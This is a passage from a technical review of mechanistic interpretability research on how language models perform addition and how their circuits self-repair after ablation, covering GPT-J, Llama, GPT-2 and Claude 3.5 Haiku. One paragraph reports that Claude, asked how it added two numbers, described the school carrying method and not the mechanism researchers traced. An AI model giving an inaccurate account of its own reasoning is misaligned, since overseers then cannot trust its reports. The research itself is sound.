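2. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into the helix for $a+b$.
3. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27 convert that helix into logits.

"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" examined the 1% of GPT-J's neurons with the most influence on the answer and found that their inputs varied mainly with the same four periods as the model's representations of numbers (2, 5, 10 and 100). When fitted waves replaced those inputs, GPT-J kept roughly 75% of the performance it had with the real inputs.

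The account had two gaps. The researchers could not isolate the multiplication in the second step, so they could only suppose that the model uses trigonometric identities. The helix for $a+b$ also fitted Llama-3.1-8B less well than it fitted the other models. They thought Llama probably uses modified algorithms, partly because Nikankin and colleagues had found neurons in Llama3-8B unlike any in GPT-J. They also acknowledged that the Clock could be one of several methods.

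Kantamneni and Tegmark conjecture that the circles work as an error-correcting code. In a preliminary test, they fitted a straight line to GPT-J's representations of the numbers and did addition by summing positions along it. The line fitted with an $R^2$ of 0.997, yet for answers below 100 this method was right less than 20% of the time, compared with over 80% for GPT-J. Neighbouring numbers are so close together on the line that small inaccuracies change the answer, whereas they are far apart on a circle with a short period. The test shows why a model would need more than the line, but it does not show that the circles correct one another's errors.

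### Twenty-eight neurons in one layer

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) examines how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers convert 14 into February. It does this even though it arranges the months in a circle and could have found the answer by moving six places round.

The researchers used interchange interventions to find where the addition happens. When they swapped in the month or the offset (the number of months to add) from another prompt just before the MLP in layer 18, the answer changed to match. After that MLP, these swaps worked much less well, but the researchers could swap in the result. They then searched the MLP for neurons whose output lies largely along the directions that carry the sum, and found 28, about 0.2% of the neurons in the layer.

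Each of the 28 neurons responds to the sum in a repeating pattern with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, and writes to the directions in the residual stream that represent the sum at that period. The neurons therefore form six clusters, one for each period. The clusters write to directions at right angles to each other, which keeps them from interfering.

| Task | Intact model | Only the 28 neurons left in layer 18's MLP | Without the 28 neurons |
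|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, numbers 1 to 100 | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% |
| Weekdays, offsets 1 to 7 | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% |
| Months, offsets 1 to 12 | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% |
| Hours, offsets 1 to 24 | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% |

Removing the 28 neurons lowered accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%, while removing all the others in that MLP lowered it only to 86%. The 28 neurons as a group therefore have no adequate backup elsewhere in the model.

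The model uses the same neurons for all four tasks. Feucht and colleagues searched separately for each task and found 15 neurons for weekdays, 16 for months and 26 for hours, and all but one of them were among the 28. When they inserted the result of "six months after August" into an unrelated sum, the model tended to answer 14. For month questions that the model gets wrong, such as twenty months after October, the method revealed the correct sum, 30, in 63% of attempts. Llama often adds correctly and then fails to convert the sum to a month. It answered every month question correctly when the sum was 12 or less, but only 55% when the sum was higher.

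Sometimes the inserted result produced 114 instead of 14. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model's calculations with months never require the hundreds digit. The six periods all divide 100, so none of the clusters can distinguish 14 from 114, which helps explain the mistake.

Another experiment is stronger evidence for a common scheme. The researchers used plain sums to find a formula for how the model represents a total at each period. They then used this formula to set the circles to a chosen total while the model answered questions about months, weekdays and hours. On average, its answers moved to the month, day or hour for that total. One formula would be unlikely to control all the clusters this way if they held unrelated rules. However, the researchers had to make the new signal ten times as strong as the original, and the method worked poorly on some individual prompts.

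### How a cluster adds

Each neuron in Llama's MLPs multiplies two quantities computed from the residual stream, and the Clock requires multiplication. On questions about hours, 17 of the 28 neurons have one quantity that depends mainly on the starting hour and another that depends mainly on the offset.

An idealized example shows why such neurons have to work together. Suppose one neuron with period 5 multiplies $\cos(2\pi a/5)$ by $\cos(2\pi b/5)$. The sums 0 + 0, 2 + 3 and 1 + 4 all leave remainder 0 after division by 5, but the neuron outputs 1 for the first, 0.65 for the second and 0.10 for the third. A second neuron that multiplies the two sines and reverses the sign outputs 0, 0.35 and 0.90, so adding the two neurons' outputs gives 1 for all three sums.

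The real neurons are less tidy. Each can only move the residual stream along one line, but the outputs of the six period-5 neurons add up to a vector that points roughly towards the correct remainder. For plain addition, all 28 neurons mix the two numbers in both quantities, so the computation is harder to follow.

### An even-number neuron under both descriptions

Two of the 28 neurons have period 2. One fires when both numbers are even, and the other when exactly one is even. On 18 + 4, the first neuron fires and supports even answers.

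This neuron looks like a heuristic. Its rule, "if both numbers are even, favour even answers", does not distinguish 22 from 20 or 24. The rule also does not apply to some sums with even results, such as 17 + 5.

A neuron that responds strongly only to sums of two even numbers would still probably pass the matching test of Nikankin and colleagues for the rule "the result is even", which covers half of all prompts. Sums of two even numbers fill half of the neuron's top-ranked list. If its weak responses to other prompts don't depend on parity, sums of two odd numbers, whose results are also even, fill a third of the remaining half. The overlap is then 67%, above the threshold. By the same calculation, the neuron would match the rule "the first number is even".

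The neuron can equally well be one channel of a code. Suppose that each cluster gives a candidate answer $c$ the score $\cos(2\pi(22-c)/T)$, and that all six clusters have equal weight. (The real weights differ.)

| Candidate | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 20 | Period 50 | Period 100 | Total | Without period 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 5 |
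| 21 or 23 | −1 | 0.309 | 0.809 | 0.951 | 0.992 | 0.998 | 3.059 | 4.059 |
| 20 or 24 | 1 | −0.809 | 0.309 | 0.809 | 0.969 | 0.992 | 3.270 | 2.270 |
| 12 or 32 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.309 | 0.809 | 3.118 | 2.118 |
| 2 or 42 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.809 | 0.309 | 3.500 | 2.500 |

The period-2 column follows the same formula as the others, with $T=2$. With all six periods, 22 leads every other answer below 100 by at least 2.5. Without period 2 it still comes first, but its lead over 21 and 23 is only 0.94.

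Feucht and colleagues did a similar experiment on the real model. When they removed only the two parity neurons, probability moved from the right answer to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity, which they describe as a blurring of the model's output. The period-100 cluster could in principle identify any number below 100 by itself, but it gives 21 and 23 almost the same score as 22, and the clusters with shorter periods help separate the right answer from its neighbours.

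In the residue code with moduli 3, 5, 7 and 11, no remainder determines another. In the scheme in the table, however, the exact remainder after division by 10 would determine the remainders for 2 and 5. Much of the information would therefore be redundant for an exact decoder, but every cluster would help a noisy one.

The parity experiment is also consistent with a bag of heuristics, since removing a rule that favours even numbers should help the odd ones. A single neuron with period 2 is therefore not enough to distinguish a bag of heuristics from a single algorithm. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports a small exploratory study in which neurons that fit the heuristic descriptions belonged to circuits for particular digits. A neuron for even results was in the circuit for the last digit, and one for results from 900 to 999 was in the circuit for the hundreds digit. The study suggests that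 such neurons may be part of a larger structured procedure rather than an alternative to one.

### Neurons that fit the scheme and neurons that do not

Other examples from Nikankin and colleagues give mixed evidence about the scheme. One neuron in layer 31 of Llama3-8B matched the rule "the tens digit of the result is 6". The ten tokens it promotes most all end in 63 or 64, including 163, 363 and 963. A wave with period 100 that peaks near 63 would promote the same numbers, so this neuron could easily be part of the scheme.

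Another neuron in the same layer favours the ten numbers from 250 to 259. A wave with any of the six periods would favour 154 and 354 as much as 254, so this neuron seems to follow a real range rule. A third neuron, from the subtraction circuit, matched the rule "the result is divisible by 8", and the numbers it favours most include 192, 288 and 384. A period of 8 does not divide 100 and does not fit the base-10 scheme.

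The two readings may therefore be right about different parts of the model. In layer 18, the common formula, the shared use across tasks and the success in setting all the circles at once favour a single scheme. But the 3,200 neurons that Nikankin and colleagues studied for each operator come from 16 layers, and some follow rules that are not part of that scheme. These rules may be separate heuristics, or they may be part of how the model turns a sum on several circles into one token.

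### Size and last digit in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how their model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They broke its internal activity into features and followed how each feature influenced later ones. One pathway estimated the size of the answer by combining "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get a sum near 92. The other pathway combined a number ending in 6 with a number ending in 9 to get a sum ending in 5. Together, these results give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

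The last-digit pathway worked like a memorized addition table for single digits. The feature for 6 and 9 also appeared in texts with no explicit sum, such as a citation to volume 36 of a journal, where the model had to predict the year 1995 by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the first volume. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude described the school method of carrying the 1, not the method the researchers had traced.

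These two pathways compute different parts of the answer, and neither can substitute for the other. Without the size estimate, the answer could be any number ending in 5, and without the last digit, it could be any number near 92. A network can thus have parallel parts that each look like a heuristic, with little functional redundancy between them.

The division of labour resembles the one between short and long periods. *Close enough?* (2026) summarizes a 2024 study in which language models represented numbers with waves. The MLPs used long waves to approximate the size of the answer, and the attention layers used short ones to find remainders. A table and a rotation are still different algorithms, even when they give the same last digit. A feature that responds to 6 and 9 but not to 7 and 8 resembles an entry in a table more than a wave in $a+b$. But some of Llama's neurons also respond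 to particular pairs. On the hours task, one period-5 neuron detects whether the starting hour is a multiple of 5 and whether the offset leaves remainder 1 when divided by 5. A set of such neurons could be described as a small table of remainders or as the multiplication step of the Clock.

### What the errors show

If the circles form a single scheme, wrong answers should match the right one on most of them. With the four periods that Kantamneni and Tegmark found in GPT-J weighted equally, the right answer scores 4, an answer off by 10 scores 3.81, and an answer off by 1 scores 1.12. Errors of 10 should therefore be the most common. As predicted, 45.7% of GPT-J's wrong numerical answers were 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high. The researchers attribute the imbalance to a general bias in the logits towards smaller numbers.

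A bag of heuristics can also produce errors of 10. If the rules for the last digit are reliable and the rules for size are vague, the model will often get the last digit right and the tens digit wrong. Claude's two pathways would fail this way whenever the size estimate was too far off. These errors are therefore poor evidence for choosing between the two readings.

The model's errors are more informative about the school method. A model that failed to carry would give answers that are 10 too low when the last digits add up to 10 or more. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that such sums were not significantly more common among the answers that were 10 too low than among the other errors.

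Models make different errors on longer sums. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) describes the carry as a continuous signal that the model has to round to a whole digit and that noise can push the wrong way. *Close enough?* reports that in a model of this kind, errors in sums of about ten digits tend to be off by one. It also reports that the accuracy of a model's arithmetic correlates with how closely its representation of the output follows sine waves. This correlation would be expected if the model used a single algorithm, but it doesn't establish that, because a bag of rules that read the same waves would also become less accurate when the waves were distorted.

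In the comparison of 50 successes with 50 failures, the number of rules that applied to a prompt did not predict failure. This counts against the simplest version of the bag of heuristics, in which wider coverage means better answers. The result is consistent with a code, because every cluster contributes to every sum and accuracy depends on whether the combined signal is clear. Heuristics could still explain the result if the rules differ in strength, or if some of the matching neurons support wrong answers as well as the right one.

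The drop of 29 points after removing one rule is also less decisive than it seems. Nikankin and colleagues expected a larger loss on prompts that the rule covers, and found one. But different neurons in a cluster respond most to different remainders. Even if the whole cluster follows one formula, removing only the period-5 neurons that respond most to remainder 2 should do the most harm to sums with that remainder.

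### Other operators, other layers and missing neurons

Nikankin and colleagues classified neurons for all four arithmetic operators, whereas the evidence for a single scheme comes mostly from addition. In GPT-J, the helix also worked well for subtracting 23 from a number. It did worse than the nine directions in which the states vary most for multiplying by 1.5, where it raised the right answer's logit by 5.16 compared with 6.65, and for dividing by 5 and solving $x - a = 0$. Kantamneni and Tegmark concluded that the model may use additional structure for these tasks.

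Different operators share many of their neurons, but not all. For an average pair of operators in Llama3-8B, 54% of the neurons that mattered for either one mattered for both, so about 70% of each operator's neurons also served the other. Multiplication needed 20 attention heads to reach a high score, while each of the other operators needed six. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) found that a small model trained on multiplication does represent the carry explicitly if the digits have spaces between them. According to the paper, this does not conflict with the findings on large models, whose training data never required them to carry systematically.

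The later layers are also poorly understood. Feucht and colleagues did not study how Llama turns 14 into February. In GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the late neurons raise and lower the logits of possible answers in periodic patterns too complicated for simple sine waves to describe.

Even in layer 18, the 28 neurons are only part of the mechanism. The researchers chose the cut-off for inclusion by eye. When only these neurons were left in that MLP, most of the errors came from sums of two large numbers, so the set probably lacks some neurons with long periods. Without the 28, the model still got 24% of sums right, far more than the 0.5% expected from guessing, so other parts of the model must contribute.

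The numbering of the weekdays is another puzzle, and Feucht and colleagues have no good explanation for it. When they inserted the results of weekday questions into plain sums, the answers came out 4 too high, as if Monday were day 5 instead of day 1. But when they set the circles directly, the results were most consistent with Saturday being 0, which would make Monday 2. Even so, removing the 28 neurons clearly damages the model's answers about weekdays.

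All the detailed studies of Llama and GPT-J used numbers that the models read and write as single tokens. Google's Gemma-2-9B splits numbers into separate digits, so it needs extra steps to combine them and may add by a different method.

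## Backup attention heads and self-repair

Self-repair is a change in later parts of a network that offsets the ablation of an earlier part. Researchers first saw it in the name experiment on GPT-2 small, where other heads copied the name once the three name movers were ablated. Several later studies examined this case, so we can compare the replacement heads with the originals in some detail.

### How the name movers choose a name

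An attention head gives each earlier token an attention weight and copies information from those tokens in proportion to the weights. Its method therefore has two parts: which tokens it attends to and what it writes about them.

GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, both numbered from zero, and its name movers are heads 9.6 and 9.9 in layer 9 and head 10.0 in layer 10. At the end of "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", they give "Mary" 59% of their attention on average. To test what the heads output, Wang and colleagues calculated each head's output as if it had attended to only one name. That name was among the output's five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time for the name movers, and less than 20% of the time for an average head.

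A name mover copies whichever name it attends to. It attends to "Mary" because four heads in layers 7 and 8 steer its attention away from "John". These heads send two signals, one for the name to avoid and one for the place in the sentence to avoid. Wang and colleagues separated the signals by inserting outputs from altered sentences, and found that the logit difference was roughly

$$2.31\,s_{\text{place}} + 0.99\,s_{\text{name}},$$

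where each $s$ is 1 if the signal is correct and −1 if it points to the wrong person. A signal about some unrelated name counts as 0, and in that case the model kept a logit difference of 2.45 out of 3.55. "Avoid this name" and "avoid this place" are different rules that normally agree, so this part of the circuit is closer to a pair of distinct heuristics than to a pair of copies.

Both rules depend on detecting that "John" occurs twice. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence that repeated "Mary" as well, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, it caused no such errors. If GPT-2 small has another way of finding the right name, that method did not reliably correct these errors.

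### Comparing the backups with the name movers

After removing the name movers, Wang and colleagues looked for the heads that now had the largest direct influence on the choice of name. They picked eight that belonged to no other group and exceeded a threshold of 2%, which they acknowledge was arbitrary, and called them backup name movers. The table shows how these heads behave in the intact model.

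| Backup heads | Attend mostly to | Copy |
|---|---|---|
| 9.0, 10.1, 10.6, 10.10 | "Mary" | "Mary" |
| 10.2, 11.9 | "Mary" and the first "John" equally | both names |
| 11.2 | the first "John" | mostly "John" |
| 9.7 | the second "John" | apparently "John" |

Only the four heads in the top row match the name movers in both what they attend to and what they write. A head that copies both names equally does not shift the prediction toward either, and the last two heads shift it toward the wrong one.

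The backups also differ from the name movers in when they act. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, analysed the model's weights and found that backup heads attend less to a name once the name movers have copied it, so removing the name movers makes the backups attend to it more. It is unclear exactly what the backups respond to. The researchers tested the obvious candidate, the direction in the residual stream that raises the logit for "Mary", by removing it from the name movers' output, but most backups hardly changed.

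This explanation cannot apply to heads 9.0 and 9.7. Two of the removed name movers, 9.6 and 9.9, are in the same layer and run in parallel with them, and the third is one layer later. Removing the name movers therefore cannot change the outputs of 9.0 and 9.7. The search picked up these two heads as ordinary contributors, and they do not compensate for the removal.

There is good evidence that the backups that do respond share a procedure with the name movers. Rushing and Nanda (2024) report in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* that backup heads sometimes move names in ordinary text, even when no part of the model has been removed. When the researchers gave the backups the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backups began copying names too. The two groups therefore respond to the same input in much the same way.

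Name movers in layer 9 may follow the same rule as some of the backup heads, which is to copy the name that is not repeated unless an earlier head already has. A layer 9 name mover may seem to copy unconditionally only because the circuit contains no earlier name movers whose output could suppress its copying. Heads 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10 would then be copies of the name movers that sit later in the network. The case is much weaker for 10.2, 11.2 and 11.9, which behave differently in the intact model.

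### The Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues guessed that the backup heads were caused by dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. McGrath and colleagues tested this guess in 2023 on a model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers, which had the architecture of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla and was trained without dropout. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and removed one attention layer or MLP layer at a time.

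McGrath and colleagues also found self-repair in a model trained without dropout. When they removed attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 contributed much more to the right answer than before. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. Dropout is therefore not necessary for self-repair, though it may still have contributed in GPT-2. They conjectured that training might occasionally break parts of a network by accident and so favor robustness. Murfet's argument about error correction is another possible explanation.

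When a middle attention layer was removed, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. Part of this came from the Hydra effect itself, in which later attention layers contribute more. The rest came from a reduction in what the researchers call erasure, in which late MLPs lower the logit of the leading answer. Attention accounted for more of the response when the removed layer was early, but for layer 23 nearly all of it came from reduced erasure. Compensation was also most predictable at layer 23, where it explained 92% of the variance in the later layers' response. The most regular self-repair in the study therefore involved hardly any replacement of one attention layer by another.

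McGrath and colleagues illustrate the difference with a toy model whose output is $x + f$, where $x$ is normally 3. If $f$ always equals $-x$, the output is 0 whether or not someone removes $x$. If $f$ is 0 when $x$ is present and 3 when it is missing, the output is always 3. Removing $x$ leaves the output unchanged in both cases, but only in the second does $f$ act as a backup for $x$.

Later work also found self-repair to be less reliable than the name experiment suggested. Rushing and Nanda removed single heads instead of whole layers and used ordinary text from models' training data. They found self-repair in several families of models, including Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it overcorrected, so the model did better without the head. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness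 Metrics Are Not Robust* that the circuit for names reproduces the model's behaviour much less well under a more precise method of ablation. Other researchers have found circuits for the task that overlap very little.

### Repair without a second mechanism

A head's direct effect is the amount its own output adds to the logit of the correct token. If nothing else changes, removing the head lowers the logit by that amount. Rushing and Nanda define self-repair as the difference between this expected drop and the actual one. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Another component that does the head's job could cause this, but so could several processes that aren't specific to that job.

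#### Rescaling by layer normalization

Before a transformer converts the residual stream into logits, it divides the stream by a number $S$ that is proportional to the stream's overall size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, because the head's output tends to point the same way as the rest of it. The model then divides by a smaller number $S'$, which enlarges everything that remains. If no other part of the model responds, the change in the right token's logit is

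$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE},$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose the logit is 10, the head supplies 1 of it, and $S$ is 2% larger than $S'$. The logit then falls by 0.82 instead of 1, because the first term gives back 0.2 and the second takes away 1.02.

Rushing and Nanda found that rescaling made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers. They treat this as only a rough indication, because the ratio takes extreme values on individual tokens and they capped it between 0 and 100% before averaging. The effect also depends on the type of ablation. For one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, rescaling helped on 91% of tokens when they replaced the head's output with one from other text, and on all tokens when they set the output to zero.

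#### Erasing neurons

Self-repair also occurs when removing one part of a model stops a later part from erasing its output. Rushing and Nanda give the example of a part that adds $x$ to a logit and a later part that subtracts $0.7x$ in response, for a net contribution of $0.3x$. Removing the first part also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by $0.3x$ instead of $x$, and the $0.7x$ difference counts as self-repair.

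They traced much of this to a few neurons at a time. Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons in each MLP layer, yet the neuron that compensated most in the last layer made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases they examined. The neurons involved varied with the text, and in Pythia-160M no neuron was among the ten that compensated most on more than 16% of tokens. About 40% of the neurons in the last layer also changed slightly, in ways that largely cancelled out, so the erasing neurons are only part of the change in an MLP.

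#### Suppression heads

Head 10.7 in GPT-2 small lowers the score of a word that earlier layers predict if that word already appears in the text. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love". Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its score, which makes "war" more likely. McDougall and colleagues call this copy suppression. When they restricted the head to copy suppression alone, it kept 77% of its effect on ordinary text.

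On the name task, the name movers copy "Mary", and heads 10.7 and 11.10 then lower its score, though not enough to change the answer. If the name movers don't copy the name, these two heads have nothing to suppress. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the self-repair among later heads to these two. Once the name movers have copied a name, suppression heads attend to it more and lower its score, while backup heads attend to it less, and raise its score when they do attend to it.

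The suppression heads also back each other up. Once head 10.7 has suppressed a word, that word is no longer a leading prediction, so head 11.10 does not suppress it. Without 10.7, the word remains a leading prediction and 11.10 suppresses it. Both heads follow the same rule, and 11.10 does more only because its input has changed, so it needs no signal that 10.7 has failed.

#### Attention weights

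*GIM* (2025), a paper on measuring the importance of a network's parts, identifies a similar problem inside attention. A head's attention weights always add up to one. If two tokens carry the same information and each gets half of the attention, blocking one shifts all the attention to the other, and the head's output does not change. Here the redundancy is in the text, and a single head can produce the repair.

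#### A numerical example

Suppose a model has only one part, a name mover, that distinguishes Mary from John. Other parts detect that a name should come next and raise the scores of both names equally. A suppression head cancels half of what the name mover adds, and an erasing neuron cancels a quarter. When we remove the name mover, the residual stream shrinks enough that every remaining contribution becomes 5% larger.

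| Contribution to the logit | "Mary", intact | "John", intact | "Mary", name mover removed | "John", name mover removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts that raise any name | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Name mover | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Suppression head | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Erasing neuron | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Total after rescaling | 10 | 9 | 9.45 | 9.45 |

The name mover's direct effect is 4, but the logit for "Mary" falls by only 0.55. By Rushing and Nanda's definition, the model has repaired 3.45 of the 4, or 86%, without a second mechanism for the task.

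Although the logit for "Mary" has almost recovered, its lead over "John" has fallen from 1 to 0, so the model can no longer choose between the names. McGrath and colleagues, and Rushing and Nanda, measured the logit of a single token relative to the average for the whole vocabulary, while Wang and colleagues measured the difference between two names. The first measure can show a high rate of repair even when the model has no backup, whereas a drop of only 5% in the second means that something else in the model still raises the logit for "Mary" above that for "John".

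### How much of the repair comes from the backups

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) measured how much each group of heads contributes to the logit difference on the name task, before and after removing the name movers.

| | Intact | Name movers removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| Eight backups | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.11 |
| The other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.17 |
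| Logit difference | 2.57 | 2.29 | −0.28 |

The groups do not sum exactly to the logit difference because MLPs and other parts also contribute. The backups supplied about half of the repair. Most of the rest came from the other heads, including the two suppression heads. The combined effect of these other heads went from opposing "Mary" to slightly favouring it, so a loss of opposition cannot fully explain their change. Wang and colleagues had also seen head 10.7 reverse its effect in this way.

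The logit difference fell by 11% in the newer study, compared with 5% in the original experiment by Wang and colleagues. This may be because the newer study used one sentence pattern and set the heads' outputs to zero, while the original used 15 patterns and replaced the outputs with averages.

The backups respond gradually. When the researchers weakened the name movers in steps of a quarter, the size of the backups' output rose almost linearly, reaching 115% of normal when the name movers were fully off. This agrees with what Ahmad and colleagues found. Since the output grew by only 15%, the backups must already have been active in the intact model. Their contribution to the right answer tripled, so the main change was in what they wrote. Head 10.6 already gave "Mary" 29% of its attention before the name movers were weakened, and its contribution rose from 0.07 to 0.21.

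To confirm that this response matters, the researchers removed the name movers and held the eight backups at their normal outputs so that the backups could not react. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57, about half of the 1.11 that the backups had gained, perhaps because rescaling and other heads made up for some of the loss.

#### Finding backups that single ablations miss

Removing one head at a time is a poor way to find backups. If a head's output matters only when the name movers are absent, removing it from the intact model changes nothing, and neither does removing an irrelevant head. The paper proves that no measurement of individual heads in the intact model can distinguish such a backup head from an irrelevant one. Its method, conditional co-ablation, has three steps.

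1. Remove each head by itself and measure how far the model's output moves.
2. Remove the name movers, then remove each remaining head as well and measure how much further the output moves.
3. Rank the heads by how much larger the second movement is than the first.

The researchers scored the ranking by ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen head that is not one. Random guessing would score 0.5. Step 1 alone scored 0.603, step 2 alone 0.758, and the full method 0.941. Removing three other heads instead of the name movers did similar damage, but the score fell to about 0.40, so the method responds to which heads are removed and not just to the damage. The method still makes mistakes. Only four of its top eight heads were on Wang and colleagues' list, though that list may be incomplete.

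The method can also distinguish backups from rescaling. When the researchers kept the normalization fixed at its original values, the backups retained 81% of the growth in their effect and the score rose to 0.983, so rescaling does not explain why these heads look like backups.

Another test examined more directly whether the backups are copies. The researchers selected heads only by their behavior in the intact model, requiring each to attend to "Mary" and tend to copy names. The three strongest heads that met both criteria were exactly the three name movers. Five weaker heads also met them, including three documented backups and two new heads, 11.1 and 11.6. With the name movers gone, preventing these five from reacting lowered the logit difference by 0.51, compared with 0.13 for similar heads that did not meet the criteria. So heads chosen for following the name movers' rule did carry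 out part of the repair.

Removing the three name movers and all eight documented backups together lowered the logit difference by 1.30, which left about half of it. Other parts of the model produce the remaining half, and nobody has shown that they also work by copying a name.

The evidence for backups on other tasks is weaker. In tests on four groups of heads in GPT-2 small, the method's ranking agreed with directly measured repair in 11 of 12 cases, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

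### Iterative inference

A network might repair itself because its layers all perform the same kind of step. According to the iterative inference hypothesis, the residual stream holds a guess at the answer, and each layer updates that guess in a way that tends to reduce the remaining error. Greff and colleagues proposed a version of this idea in 2017 for networks other than transformers, and Rushing and Nanda use it to explain self-repair in transformers.

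Suppose the target logit for the right answer is 8 and each of four layers adds half of what is still missing. The layers add 4, 2, 1 and 0.5, which makes 7.5. If we remove the first layer, the other three add 4, 2 and 1, which makes 7. The first layer's direct effect was 4, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.5. Each later layer doubles its contribution by applying the same rule to a different input, though an observer might conclude that the network had switched to backup methods.

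In the name task, the hypothesis is that an earlier part of the model marks the sentence as requiring a name. The first head able to supply the name does so, and perhaps also signals that the job is done. If that head is missing, the mark remains and a later head supplies the name. The backups' behaviour fits this account well, since they copy names when they receive the name movers' input but not when the copying has already happened.

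Rushing and Nanda tested whether a head's output carries a "job done" signal by adding that output to the head's own input. If it does, the head's direct effect should shrink. The direct effect of head 21.1 in GPT-2 medium did shrink, in proportion to how much of its output they added. But other heads produced more of the same output, and some showed a mixture of the two responses.

The hypothesis may describe some jobs within a network but not the network as a whole. Rushing and Nanda observed informally that some basic heads, such as those that attend to the previous token, do not seem to be self-repaired. Circuits in which one head depends on another's output are also hard to repeat at every layer. The name task needs heads that detect the repetition, then heads that steer attention, then heads that copy, and only the copying looks iterative.

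The most recent evidence concerns how neighbouring layers interact in intact models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared each layer's output with the next layer's using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposites. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, the average for neighbouring layers was about −0.2. Unrelated vectors with thousands of dimensions would almost never score below −0.1. Layers further apart showed no such opposition.

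When Patrawala and colleagues strengthened or weakened a layer's output, the next layer adjusted its correction in proportion. In the model OLMo 7B, this pattern was absent 5% of the way through training and had begun to form by 21%. They interpret it as a process in which one layer adds candidate features and the next removes the unsuitable ones.

This supports the hypothesis's claim that later layers correct earlier ones. It does not show that successive layers attempt the same task, because cancelling part of an output is a different task from producing it. It also suggests that much of the self-repair in these models doesn't require a backup component. If each layer cancels part of the previous layer's output, removing a layer also removes the cancellation, as with the erasing neurons. But this cannot explain self-repair in the name task, because GPT-2 was one of the two model families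 that did not show the pattern.

### Copies or heuristics

Self-repair supports premise 3 of the argument from redundancy less than people generally think. In some cases of self-repair, no second part does the job, so there are no two methods to compare. If iterative inference is right, even for only some jobs, self-repair would be an expected result of running one procedure many times.

The name task does have a second set of heads, and the most closely studied of them look like copies of the name movers. They attend to the same name, write the same thing and respond to the same input. But they account for only part of the repair, and some of the other heads on the original list behave differently enough that they could be following other rules. The name task is also a single task in a small model from 2019, and studies of larger models have mostly measured how much repair occurs without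 identifying the rule each replacement follows.

The clearest case of different methods in this circuit is a pair of signals, one marking the name to avoid and the other marking its position. Wang and colleagues found the pair by building sentences in which the two signals conflicted and checking which one the model followed, not by removing a part and seeing that the model still worked.

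## Different circuits found for the same task

Researchers can see self-repair only after they damage a network, but they can also search an undamaged network for several circuits that each perform the same task. Two groups did this in 2026 and drew conclusions that seem to conflict. Chen, Jin and colleagues concluded in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* that a single model contains many distinct mechanisms for one task, while Bayat Makou and colleagues concluded that many different circuits can come from one mechanism.

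### A search that penalizes reused connections

Chen and colleagues treated GPT-2 small as a graph of about 32,500 connections, each carrying the output of one part of the model to a later part. A circuit is a subset of these connections. The main task was again to choose between two names, so guessing would be right half the time.

They adapted a search method that Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*. The method gives every connection a switch and adjusts all the switches together, without changing the model's weights. A connection that is off transmits zero. The search minimizes

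$$F + \lambda_1 S + \lambda_2 C + \lambda_3 O,$$

where each $\lambda$ sets the weight of a term.

- Fidelity ($F$) is the loss when the circuit runs alone.
- Sparsity ($S$) rises with the number of connections that are on.
- Completeness ($C$) is lowest when the rest of the model, without the circuit, is undecided between the possible answers.
- Overlap ($O$) rises when the search switches on connections that belong to an earlier circuit.

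The overlap term is the new one. It produced two circuits for the name task that each work perfectly in isolation.

| Circuit | Connections | Accuracy of the circuit alone | Accuracy of the model without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,158 | 100% | 46.2% |
| B | 1,289 | 100% | 45.8% |

The circuits share 96 of the 2,351 connections that appear in at least one of them, an overlap of 4.1%. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 connections, an overlap of 1.9%, though Chen and colleagues describe the 4.1% as close to chance. Without the penalty, two searches from different random starting points found circuits that overlapped by 18.5%. On eight other benchmarks, which covered grammar and Python documentation, pairs found with the penalty overlapped by 5% to 11%.

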